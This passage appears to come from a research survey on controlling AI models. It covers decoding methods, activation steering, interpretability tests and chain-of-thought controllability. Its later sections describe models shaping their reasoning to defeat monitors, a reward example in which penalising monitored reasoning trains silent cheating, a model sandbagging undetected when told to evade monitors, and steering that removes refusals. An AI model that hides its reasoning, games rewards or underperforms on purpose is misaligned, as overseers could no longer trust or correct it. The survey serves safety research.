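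The guarantee does not cover rare outputs. An output that appears in 1% of samples has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the 104 samples. "Unreachable" therefore means unlikely, not impossible, under the requests the tester chose to sample. An attacker who searches for unusual prompts is not sampling from those requests and may still find a harmful output.

The result also depends on the measuring function. Cheng and colleagues score formality with a neural network, and their guarantee is based on those scores even if a human reader would disagree with them. They state that the guarantee doesn't transfer to a different set of requests, starting texts or measurements. A developer who fine-tunes the model would also have to repeat the test.

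### What models could and could not do

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for text with a given formality score, allowing an error of up to 0.1 and up to five turns. After each miss, the next message gave the requested and actual scores. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range of formality from 90% of starting texts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

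Feedback didn't always bring the output much closer to the target. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for text that was 96.31% formal and wrote a passage that scored 99.72%. After being told this was too formal, it produced sentences scoring 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and its fifth attempt was identical to its second. These misses were within the tolerance, so they would not count against the model's controllability, but a user who wanted slightly less formal text would have seen almost no change.

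Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range. Without examples, the largest was still off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

A model's controllability on one task was a poor guide to its controllability on another. When the target was the average length of the words in a sentence, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B, which did best on formality, tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. It was fully controllable when asked for an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B also usually gave the right kind of number, but it was not controllable on this task, because a model can have a high average and still be unable to give one of the two answers from some starting texts.

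Text-to-image models seldom produced the number of objects requested. The prompts asked for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, and covered 80 kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Asking for more objects generally produced more of them, with a correlation above 0.9 between the number requested and the number produced. When prompts asked for an object in a corner, models tended to put it in the centre.

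An image model can be able to produce every level of colour saturation without reliably producing the level a user requests. FLUX-s and SDXL both covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The main text of *GenCtrl* calls saturation uncontrollable, but by the paper's own definitions these two models failed on calibration.

These models are all small by current standards, and leading commercial models may do such tasks easily. But the results show that developers have to measure control on each task, because a model can do well on a similar task, or on average, and still be hard to control on a particular one.

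### Prompts and ranked instructions

Prompting is the easiest way to control a model's output and the only one available to every user. In most products, several parties contribute to the prompt. A *system* message sets general rules, a *developer* message describes the product, and the *user* message contains the request. These instructions can conflict, so companies train models to prioritize them, usually in that order.

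A pharmacy might instruct its assistant to discuss only medicines. If a customer asks for help with a tax return, the model should follow the pharmacy's instruction. A request for short answers doesn't conflict with that instruction, so the model should follow both. Text inside a photograph or a web page should rank below all three messages, because it is material for the model to work on and doesn't come from anyone entitled to give the model instructions.

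Developers teach the ranking by training the model on conflicting instructions and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked one. The software marks where each message comes from, but the model processes all of them as one series of tokens, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will follow the higher-ranked instruction. Following the ranking is therefore learned behaviour, and like refusals, it can fail on inputs unlike the training examples. The ranking also only determines whose target the model should follow, and the model may still be unable to meet that target.

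An instruction to stop has the same weakness, since it is only more text. An operator who needs to be sure a model stops must end the program or withdraw the model's permissions, because neither step depends on how the model responds.

Even without any conflict, prompts give uneven control over how expert an answer is. The level matters because a single default can't suit both novices and experts. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers that explain basic concepts without jargon, while experts want dense answers that begin with the conclusion and leave out the basics.

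Much of the evidence on steering comes from attempts to make models imitate students. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) used prompts to give models some skills and withhold others, then tested them on multiple-choice questions. Claude followed these limits best, GPT-4o came second, and DeepSeek followed them least even though it was strong at the questions themselves, so high ability did not bring good control. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 did not make more realistic students, and that smaller or open models gave the best results. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that when models reason aloud as novices, their reasoning is too coherent, wordy and confident. This is probably because they learned mostly from expert explanations, and then from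 people's ratings, which favour polished answers.

### Choosing among possible continuations

Developers can also intervene while the model writes. In *constrained decoding*, software checks which tokens the required format allows at each step, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

new p(token) = p(token) / (total probability of the allowed tokens).

Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12, "no" 0.08 and all other tokens 0.80. Discarding the other tokens and rescaling gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Unlike a prompt, this constraint guarantees the format, provided the answer isn't cut short. But most of the discarded 0.80 may have belonged to "I can't tell from this picture". In that case, the constraint replaces an expression of doubt with a definite answer, and the software that reads the form can't detect the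 change.

Software can't check most qualities that users care about, such as accuracy, against a grammar. *Reward-guided decoding* handles these qualities by scoring possible continuations. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) applies it to descriptions of pictures, where users may want different things. A blind person may want a description to mention only what is in the picture, while someone producing captions as training data may accept some errors in exchange for more detail.

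They score a description y of a picture by

s(y) = w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y),

where r₁ rewards precision (naming few objects that are absent), r₂ rewards recall (naming many that are present), and the user sets w between 0 and 1. The model writes 30 possible next sentences, the system adds the one with the highest score to the description, and the process repeats until the description ends. In one of their examples with w = 0.5, a sentence about boats on a lake scored 1.14 for precision and 0.10 for recall, a total of 0.62. A sentence about a golf course scored −0.15 and 0.08, a total of −0.04, so the boats went into the description.

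The precision score comes from a small vision-language model that Mañas and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse descriptions. It picked the better one 82% of the time on held-out pairs from the same sources, but 68% on a separate dataset. For recall, an object detector lists what is in the picture, and the system counts how many nouns in the description match something on the list. (It counts nouns, not objects found, so "boat" and "ship" could both earn credit for one vessel.)

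The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

| Method | Named objects that are absent | Present objects that are named |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.05% | 81.30% |
| Ordinary decoding, with the desired qualities in the prompt | 13.50% | 80.38% |
| Guided, w = 1 | 4.53% | 76.04% |
| Guided, w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 78.63% |
| Guided, w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 81.56% |
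| Guided, w = 0 | 24.20% | 85.23% |

Changing w shifts the output over a wide range, but the prompt has little effect. At w = 0.25, the model named about half as many absent objects as with ordinary decoding, with no loss of recall. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.2-Vision, a newer model that already named fewer absent objects because of its safety and preference training. At w = 1, its rate of naming absent objects fell from 5.82% to 4.38%, and recall fell by about 2 points. The prompt raised that model's rate to 6.14% and made its descriptions 75% longer.

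In *GenCtrl*'s terms, w gives good reach but isn't calibrated. A user can't use it to request an error rate of 5%, and the best setting depends on the pictures. Mañas and colleagues reduced errors without losing recall at w ≈ 0.25 on COCO and at w = 1 on AMBER, another set of pictures. They attribute the difference to the number of objects in each picture. Their detector found an average of 21.4 in COCO and 9.9 in AMBER.

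Generating extra candidate sentences slows decoding. A description took 1.35 seconds with ordinary decoding, 6.79 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence, and 14.78 seconds with 30. Ten candidates gave an error rate of 5.76%, which is most of the benefit of 30 in about half the time. Choosing sentence by sentence is also much more efficient than generating whole descriptions and keeping the best. Five candidates per sentence produced fewer errors than 30 complete descriptions.

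A reward controls only what it measures, and these two measure only which objects a description names. A description could therefore score well and still give the wrong number of boats or put them on the wrong side of the lake.

### Setting the level of expertise

The Virginia research introduced in the first section uses the term *expert-default bias* for the tendency of multi-modal models to answer at an expert level whatever level the user wants. The proposed remedy, *Guided Decoding*, adjusts the proficiency of the model's reasoning during generation without changing the weights. The abstract gives no formula or measured results, so it isn't enough to judge how well the method works.

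*PS²* (2026) documents a similar idea for simulated students. It runs a strong language model alongside a weak one, which the researchers fine-tuned to make the conceptual and procedural errors that learners make. At each token it mixes the two models' logits (token scores). In its simplest form, the mixture is

mixed logits = λ · strong logits + (1 − λ) · weak logits,

where λ sets the level. Take a question with two possible answers, on which the strong model gives the right one a probability of 90% and the weak model 20% (invented figures). At λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the mixture gives it 38%, 60% and 79%. The levels come out in the right order on this question because λ moves the logits in a straight line between the two models.

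Prompts don't reliably control the proficiency of a simulated student. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports that when prompts asked for five to seven levels of proficiency, some levels came out in the wrong order, so that a supposedly better student scored lower, whereas *PS²* kept finer levels in order.

However, simulating a beginner is different from explaining something to one. A trainee teacher may want to practise on a simulated pupil who makes mistakes with fractions. A patient wants a simple but correct account of a diagnosis, and mixing in a model trained to make errors would lower the level of the answer by making it less accurate. The model mixed in for the patient would have to write plainly and get the facts right. Anyone testing a method against expert-default bias should therefore measure accuracy and reading level separately, because a fall in accuracy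 could otherwise be mistaken for success.

Related methods already guide vision-language models toward *better* reasoning. They usually start from the model's own logits and add the difference between a guiding model and a weaker one:

new logits = base logits + λ · (guide logits − weaker logits).

Subtracting the weaker model's logits removes what it shares with the guide and leaves the effect of the guide's extra training. *ProxyThinker* (2025) uses a small model trained in visual reasoning as the guide, so the larger model doesn't need retraining. *ThinkOmni* (2026) points out that such methods need a suitable guide that accepts the same kinds of input, and that the models must share a vocabulary, or their scores refer to different tokens. Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026) argue that a fixed λ ignores how certain the models are about a particular input, so they adjust each model's weight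 case by case.

### Adding a vector to the internal state

*Activation steering* changes the model's internal state instead of its scores. Researchers collect activations at one layer for two sets of inputs, such as formal and informal texts, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(activations for formal text) − mean(activations for informal text).

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at that layer:

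h′ = h + c · v.

A positive c should make the output more formal and a negative one less so. Later layers process h′ like any other activation, so the change can affect the whole answer, in content as well as style. Zou and colleagues used a related method to remove the shift toward "safe" that pictures cause in a vision-language model. Researchers can also take the vector from a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, as *Dictionary Aligned Concept Control* (2026) does for multi-modal models.

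Steering can correct a bias as well as set a style. *Trust Me, I’m an Expert* (2026) tested 11 text models on mathematical, legal and medical questions and found them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it was attributed to a more expert source. Steering the models away from this bias improved their accuracy.

The same steering strength c can have very different effects on different inputs, even though c is continuous and so seems to offer finer control than a prompt. Suppose the output sounds formal only if the activation's component along v is at least 1, and c adds 2. An input that starts at −1 just reaches the threshold, one that starts at −3 stays informal, and one that starts at 4 ends at 6, which may be far outside the range that the later layers processed in training. The text can then become repetitive or incoherent.

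Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered how much multi-modal models relied on one kind of input over another, and found that sensitivity to steering varied so much between inputs that a single steering strength was hard to calibrate. They reduced the strength for sensitive inputs, which gave better control than ordinary steering and kept errors in the generated text low.

### Comparing the methods

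*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, compares control methods by effectiveness, locality, generality, interpretability and efficiency. Locality means much the same here as in model editing. The table below uses similar criteria and adds the access each method requires. The evidence for each row comes from different tasks and models, so the rows don't form a ranking.

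| Method | Reliability | Side effects | Cost in use | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Varies with model, task and starting text | Can change length and content | Very low | Ordinary interface |
| Constrained decoding | Certain for a format that software can check | Can force a wrong answer | Low | Token scores, or a provider that offers the feature |
| Reward-guided decoding | Good for what the reward measures | May lose other qualities, such as recall | High: 11 times slower with 30 candidates | Ability to continue a partial answer |
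| Mixing logits | Keeps levels in order better than prompts | Can bring in the weaker model's errors | One or two extra models | Scores for every token, and a shared vocabulary |
| Activation steering | Varies with the input | Can damage the text or weaken refusals | Very low once the vector is known | Internal activations |
| Fine-tuning | Varies widely | Can change unrelated behaviour | None after training | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

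Mañas and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons of fine-tuning and guided decoding. On COCO, versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to describe pictures more accurately named absent objects at rates from 5.4% to 16.1%, compared with 4.53% for guided decoding at w = 1. The fine-tuned figures come from several teams with different decoding settings, so small differences mean little. A clearer advantage of guided decoding is that w can change with every request, while fine-tuning fixes one compromise for all users. The same reward models also worked with two other vision-language models without retraining.

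Developers with less access to a model have fewer ways to steer it. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface can always write prompts, and can always request several complete answers and keep the one with the best score. Sentence-by-sentence selection requires an interface that can continue a partial answer. Mixing logits requires scores for the whole vocabulary, and activation steering generally requires running the model oneself. In their work on bias in vision-language models, Jung, Chai and Wang argue that changing internal representations can also make a model perform worse, and they adjust its logits instead.

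For a fixed format, constrained decoding is the obvious choice, as long as the format includes a way to decline. For matters of degree, such as formality or detail, a developer can start with a prompt and move to a method that takes more resources if tests show that the prompt falls short. *GenCtrl* could provide those tests, because its input u can be a sentence, a steering vector or a decoding weight. A developer could run the same requests from the same starting texts under each method and compare coverage and calibration. Cheng and colleagues have so far tested only prompts.

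## How do interpretability and controllability affect each other?

Finding the feature that represents a concept inside a model may not be enough to control that concept by turning the feature up or down. In experiments on CLIP, only 10% to 15% of the model's neurons and features could steer its output precisely. The steering experiments below used text-only language models, so they provide little evidence about images.

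### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two jobs, using sets of 500 concepts and two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The first job was to detect whether a passage contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

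The second task was steering, in which the model answered an ordinary instruction while the method pushed it to include the concept. Another language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. It is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent essay about the bridge scores zero if the user asked for a cake recipe.

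| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| One vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
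| Linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled examples made them much better detectors but slightly lowered their steering score.

A small example shows how a good detector can be a poor steering direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers,

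h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n,

where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The best detector is h₁ − h₂, which equals s exactly. But steering along that detector's direction, (1, −1), raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1. That increases s by 2 and also reduces n by 1, so the text changes in formality too. The direction (1, 0) would change s alone, yet as a detector it would confuse the concept with formality.

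Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they have separate vectors for detecting a feature and for rebuilding the activation. Wu and colleagues steered with the rebuilding vectors. They suspected that poor labels were part of the trouble. A language model had written the labels, which tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up that suspicion. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag. They then steered with the best matches. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Also filtering for features that strongly affect the output made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for much of the gain.

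Prompting still did better, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen also kept at most 50 matches per forum, all for tags that appeared on at least 50 posts. Their result shows that some features steer the model well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find such a feature for it. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

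### Judging an explanation by intervention

Steering can still help interpretability as a test of whether a feature has the right name. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose making this a standard test. An explanation method turns an activation x into named features z. The tester raises one feature, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the model continue from there:

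x → z → z′ (with one feature raised) → x′ → new text.

If the feature stands for coffee, the new text should mention coffee. The *intervention success rate* is how often this happens. A second metric is the text's coherence, because text that only repeats the word "coffee" would count as a success but be useless.

Bhalla and colleagues tested ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts on four models. The two most successful established explanation methods were lenses, which convert an internal state into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. They succeeded roughly 50% and 60% of the time when the text stayed about as coherent as normal. Linear probes had classified every training and test sentence correctly but needed much larger edits to have an effect. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned incidental features of the example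 sentences. Some sparse autoencoder features had misleading labels. One labeled "references to coffee" responded to beans, and raising it produced text about coffee only some of the time.

In the three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. The comparison among the methods favors the lenses, because success meant that a particular word appeared, and the lenses are made of particular words. The lenses could not make a model answer in French, for example.

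Intervention is a good way to test an explanation of a model, but its success should not be the definition of a correct explanation. An edit can fail even when the explanation is right. It can also succeed when the explanation is slightly wrong. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" may actually represent beans, yet amplifying it strongly can still make the model produce coffee. A successful edit is stronger evidence when the edit is small and unrelated behaviour stays the same.

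Later papers propose tests that provide this kind of detail. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests whether an estimate of how part of a model works supports a specific intervention that the researcher has declared. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six measurements: whether an intervention can reach the target, whether reversing its sign reverses the effect, how the effect grows with strength, whether feedback can guide the intervention toward different targets, what else changes, and whether it works on new inputs. A feature could pass the first test and fail the rest, so its name might be right even though it would be a poor way to control the model.

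### Control over the written reasoning

A chain of thought raises a different problem, because the model writes the evidence that people use to oversee it. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) use the term *CoT controllability* for a model's ability to shape its reasoning text in ways that could defeat a monitor. Deliberate evasion is hard to produce in a test, so they instead measured whether a model follows a user's instructions about its reasoning.

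The CoT-Control test contains over 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with one instruction. A model might have to reason about genetics without writing "chromosome", use only lower-case letters, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports controllability scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for the 13 models in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "chromosome"-type instructions 5% of the time. The same models followed such instructions far more often in their final answers, so they could understand and carry them out. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

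Larger open models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer or faced harder problems. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small OLMo model. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. Prompts automatically optimised for compliance worked on the instructions used to develop them but generalised poorly to new ones.

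Ignoring 95% of a user's instructions would be a serious defect in an answer, but OpenAI calls the same failure in reasoning "a feature, not a bug". An answer should match what the user asked for, while reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it depends on what the model is actually doing. A model that can write any reasoning regardless of its plan can break that dependence.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad sessions when the model makes no attempt to hide anything, and the model can remove the signs in a share c of those sessions. The monitor then catches

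0.8 · (1 − c).

It catches 76% when c is 5%, but only 32% when c is 60%. The CoT-Control score doesn't estimate c, though, because hiding a plan is a different task from avoiding a word, and a model would also need a reason to hide its plan.

Operators can have good reasons to want control over how a model reasons. A hospital in Madrid might want a model to reason in Spanish so that its staff can check the text, but this only works if the model can change its reasoning on request. Ideally, models would reason in the requested language but be unable to leave out anything important.

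### Adding, restyling and leaving out

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found some evidence that leaving things out is a separate ability from adding or restyling text. They gave twelve models eight kinds of instruction. Three asked for additions, such as a number before each sentence. Three asked for a change of style, such as capital letters or Spanish. Two asked for suppression (leaving out a certain word, or avoiding the first person). Models that were good at one kind of addition or restyling tended to be good at the others (average rank correlation 0.61), and the two suppression scores also rose together (0.74). The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29.

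For two of the models, a single average would hide differences between instructions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column is the unweighted average score across all eight instructions.

| Model | Spanish | Capital letters | Leaving out a word | Avoiding the first person | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

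On average, Qwen3.6-27B has about twice as much control over its reasoning as MiniMax-M3. But MiniMax-M3 is much better at leaving things out of its reasoning, which is closer to the behavior that would undermine monitoring.

Van Deventer and colleagues then compared control with monitorability on six tests from the study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The clearest result came from physics problems on which the monitor had to identify the theorems a model had applied. All six addition and style scores rose with monitorability, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74, while the scores for leaving out a word and avoiding the first person fell, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. A test with hints showed the same pattern more weakly. On a test with suggestions that encouraged wrong moral judgments, every kind of control rose with monitorability. The remaining three tests gave weak or mixed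 results.

Twelve models are too few to establish much, and Van Deventer and colleagues call the correlations descriptive. On the physics test, all twelve monitorability scores lay between 0.87 and 0.96, so small errors could reorder the models. The suppression scores measure habit as well as control, because a model that already writes impersonally gets a high score without controlling anything. In a separate experiment, GLM-5.2's reasoning scored 0.79 on avoiding the first person when it had no instruction to do so, and 0.84 when it did.

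The study makes low CoT-Control scores less reassuring. Helping models past their habitual opening words led them to follow many of the instructions to add or restyle text, but had less consistent effects on instructions to suppress it. Some low scores therefore reflect difficulty in starting differently, and a model would not need to start differently to omit or invent something later in its reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which a little fine-tuning, or better prompts with demonstrations, increased control. A low score for one version of a model, with one kind of prompt, is weak evidence about what the model could do after adaptation.

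### Rewarding clean-looking reasoning

Some training choices reduce the information in a chain of thought and encourage obfuscation, according to Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Van Deventer and colleagues. This can happen even if nobody intends the model to hide anything. The risk arises when developers use a monitor's verdict on the reasoning as part of the reward.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. To discourage cheating, the developer subtracts 0.9 points whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning.

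| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The developer wants the penalty to favour honest attempts, but training will favour silent cheating, where the model cheats without writing down its plan, if the model ever produces it. This is because the penalty applies only to the text, and cheating still earns reward. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. If cheating were so complicated that the model had to write down its plan, it could not cheat silently, and the penalty would work as intended.

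Leaving the reasoning out of the reward reduces this risk but may not remove it. Drori and colleagues (2025), also cited by Van Deventer and colleagues, reported that supervising only a model's outputs can obscure its reasoning. One plausible reason is that the same weights produce both, so a habit learned in answers can spread to the reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. It also said it would report CoT controllability alongside monitorability for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

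### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought (CoT) and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. A Forkast article about Astra's system card gives CoT controllability as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If OpenAI measured this the same way as the March study, Astra's score was about four times the highest score among that study's 13 models.

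When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked for evasion, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to passages that *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes from the system card. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

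Lower monitorability also makes some favourable safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a fall in the share of bad cases caught from, for example, 80% to 40% would halve the number of flags even if behaviour hadn't changed. OpenAI reports other alignment tests that also favour Astra, so weaker detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On 9 September, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

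Astra's greater control over its reasoning may not be why it is harder to monitor than Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so part of its reasoning never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm. The two models differ in their control over their reasoning and perhaps in how much of it they have to write out, and comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences.

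OpenAI's main reassurance is that it has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, calls OpenAI's claims about hidden reasoning unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right, those tasks may not be very short, because Astra can do some reasoning without writing it out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Its benchmark had too few long tasks to measure this reliably.

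OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Internal features are an obvious candidate. They are weak at steering, but that matters less here because a monitor only has to detect misbehaviour. In *AxBench*, simple methods detected concepts from activations about as well as a language model did by reading the passage, and activations are available even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. But those methods were trained on labelled examples of ordinary topics. A monitor for concealed sabotage would need examples of a model concealing sabotage, and developers would have to check that a monitor trained on staged cases also works on real ones.

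## Does improving one requirement weaken another, and can one score cover all four?

Improving a model on one requirement can weaken it on another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) examines five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far to rely on an answer). It goes through all ten pairs and describes harmful side effects that can arise between them. For example, differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, can increase bias.

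Only two of those aims, robustness and explainability, are among the four requirements here. The four form six pairs, and the requirements in each pair can help each other in some ways and conflict in others.

| Pair | How they support each other | How they conflict | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and robustness | Safety training on varied inputs makes refusals hold on unfamiliar ones | Stronger refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests | Strong for text, thinner for pictures |
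| Alignment and interpretability | Inspecting a model can expose an objective that ordinary tests miss | Rewarding harmless-looking reasoning can teach a model to leave its plans out | Moderate, mostly from models with planted flaws |
| Alignment and controllability | Operators can correct a model that breaks a norm | Full obedience includes harmful orders, and steering can weaken refusals | Certain for full obedience, moderate for steering |
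| Robustness and interpretability | Adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients readable, and known features can help block attacks | Little direct conflict, but the training can cost accuracy | Good for image classifiers, weak for models that write answers |
| Robustness and controllability | A model that ranks instructions reliably resists ones planted in its inputs | Resisting planted instructions could make a model ignore legitimate ones | Good that control varies between inputs, weak for the conflict |
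| Interpretability and controllability | Changing a feature tests its label and may steer the output | A model that controls its reasoning text can hide things from a monitor | Moderate for text, weak for pictures |

### Readable gradients and lost accuracy

Training an image classifier to resist adversarial changes can make its decisions easier to understand. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to a picture measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. In an ordinary classifier, a plot of this gradient looks mostly like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that after adversarial training the plot followed edges and shapes that people recognise.

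They also argued that robustness can unavoidably reduce accuracy, and proved it for a simple kind of data. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The input also has d weak features, each of which is η · y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

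Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.06. That is enough to turn the average weak feature from 0.03 into −0.03, so the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is safe, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1, but its accuracy is only p. If p is 95%, robustness costs about 5 points. More generally, they proved that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has accuracy under this attack of at most

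δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 95%, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The example also suggests why the gradients become readable. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from relying on thousands of faint patterns that people can't see, so it relies more on things they can recognise. An ordinary classifier's noisy gradient is just as faithful, since it correctly shows what that classifier is sensitive to. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, which reduces its accuracy but not its interpretability.

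The proof applies only where the useful features are weak enough for the attacker to reverse. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them much larger than the changes researchers usually allow an attacker. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist for those datasets, and the accuracy lost in practice comes from the training methods. More robustness also does not always make a model's gradients more readable. In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, and find that both accuracy and the readability of gradients depend on which of these a model has.

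These results are all about classifiers. For foundation models, there is better evidence that interpretability helps robustness than the reverse. For example, researchers made CLIP more resistant to misleading text in images by suppressing selected features.

### Obedience, steering and refusals

A user who can make a model produce any output can make it produce harmful ones, so giving everyone full control is incompatible with alignment, however good the training. The conflict disappears if controllability requires only that authorized people can steer the model to any target within A(x), the set of acceptable outputs, and that operators can always stop or correct it. For example, a pharmacy can set its assistant's tone and subjects but cannot make it recommend a fatal dose.

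Steering can cause a second conflict even when the user's target is harmless. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found, in each, a direction r in the activations that largely determined whether the model refused. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Suppose a developer steers the same layer with some other vector v, such as one for humour. The new activation h + c · v has a component along r of

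h · r + c (v · r).

If v · r is −0.2 and the steering strength c is 5, steering lowers the refusal component by 1, even though the developer only wanted the model to make jokes. The developer can prevent this by first subtracting from v the part that lies along r, so that steering leaves the refusal component unchanged at that layer.

This correction may not be enough. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering in random directions made models comply with some harmful requests that they had refused. When activations have thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so overlap with r probably explains little of the effect. Steering may instead push activations outside the range covered by safety training. If so, a developer has to re-test refusals for every steering vector and strength, including vectors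 whose labels are unrelated to safety.

### Looking for hidden objectives

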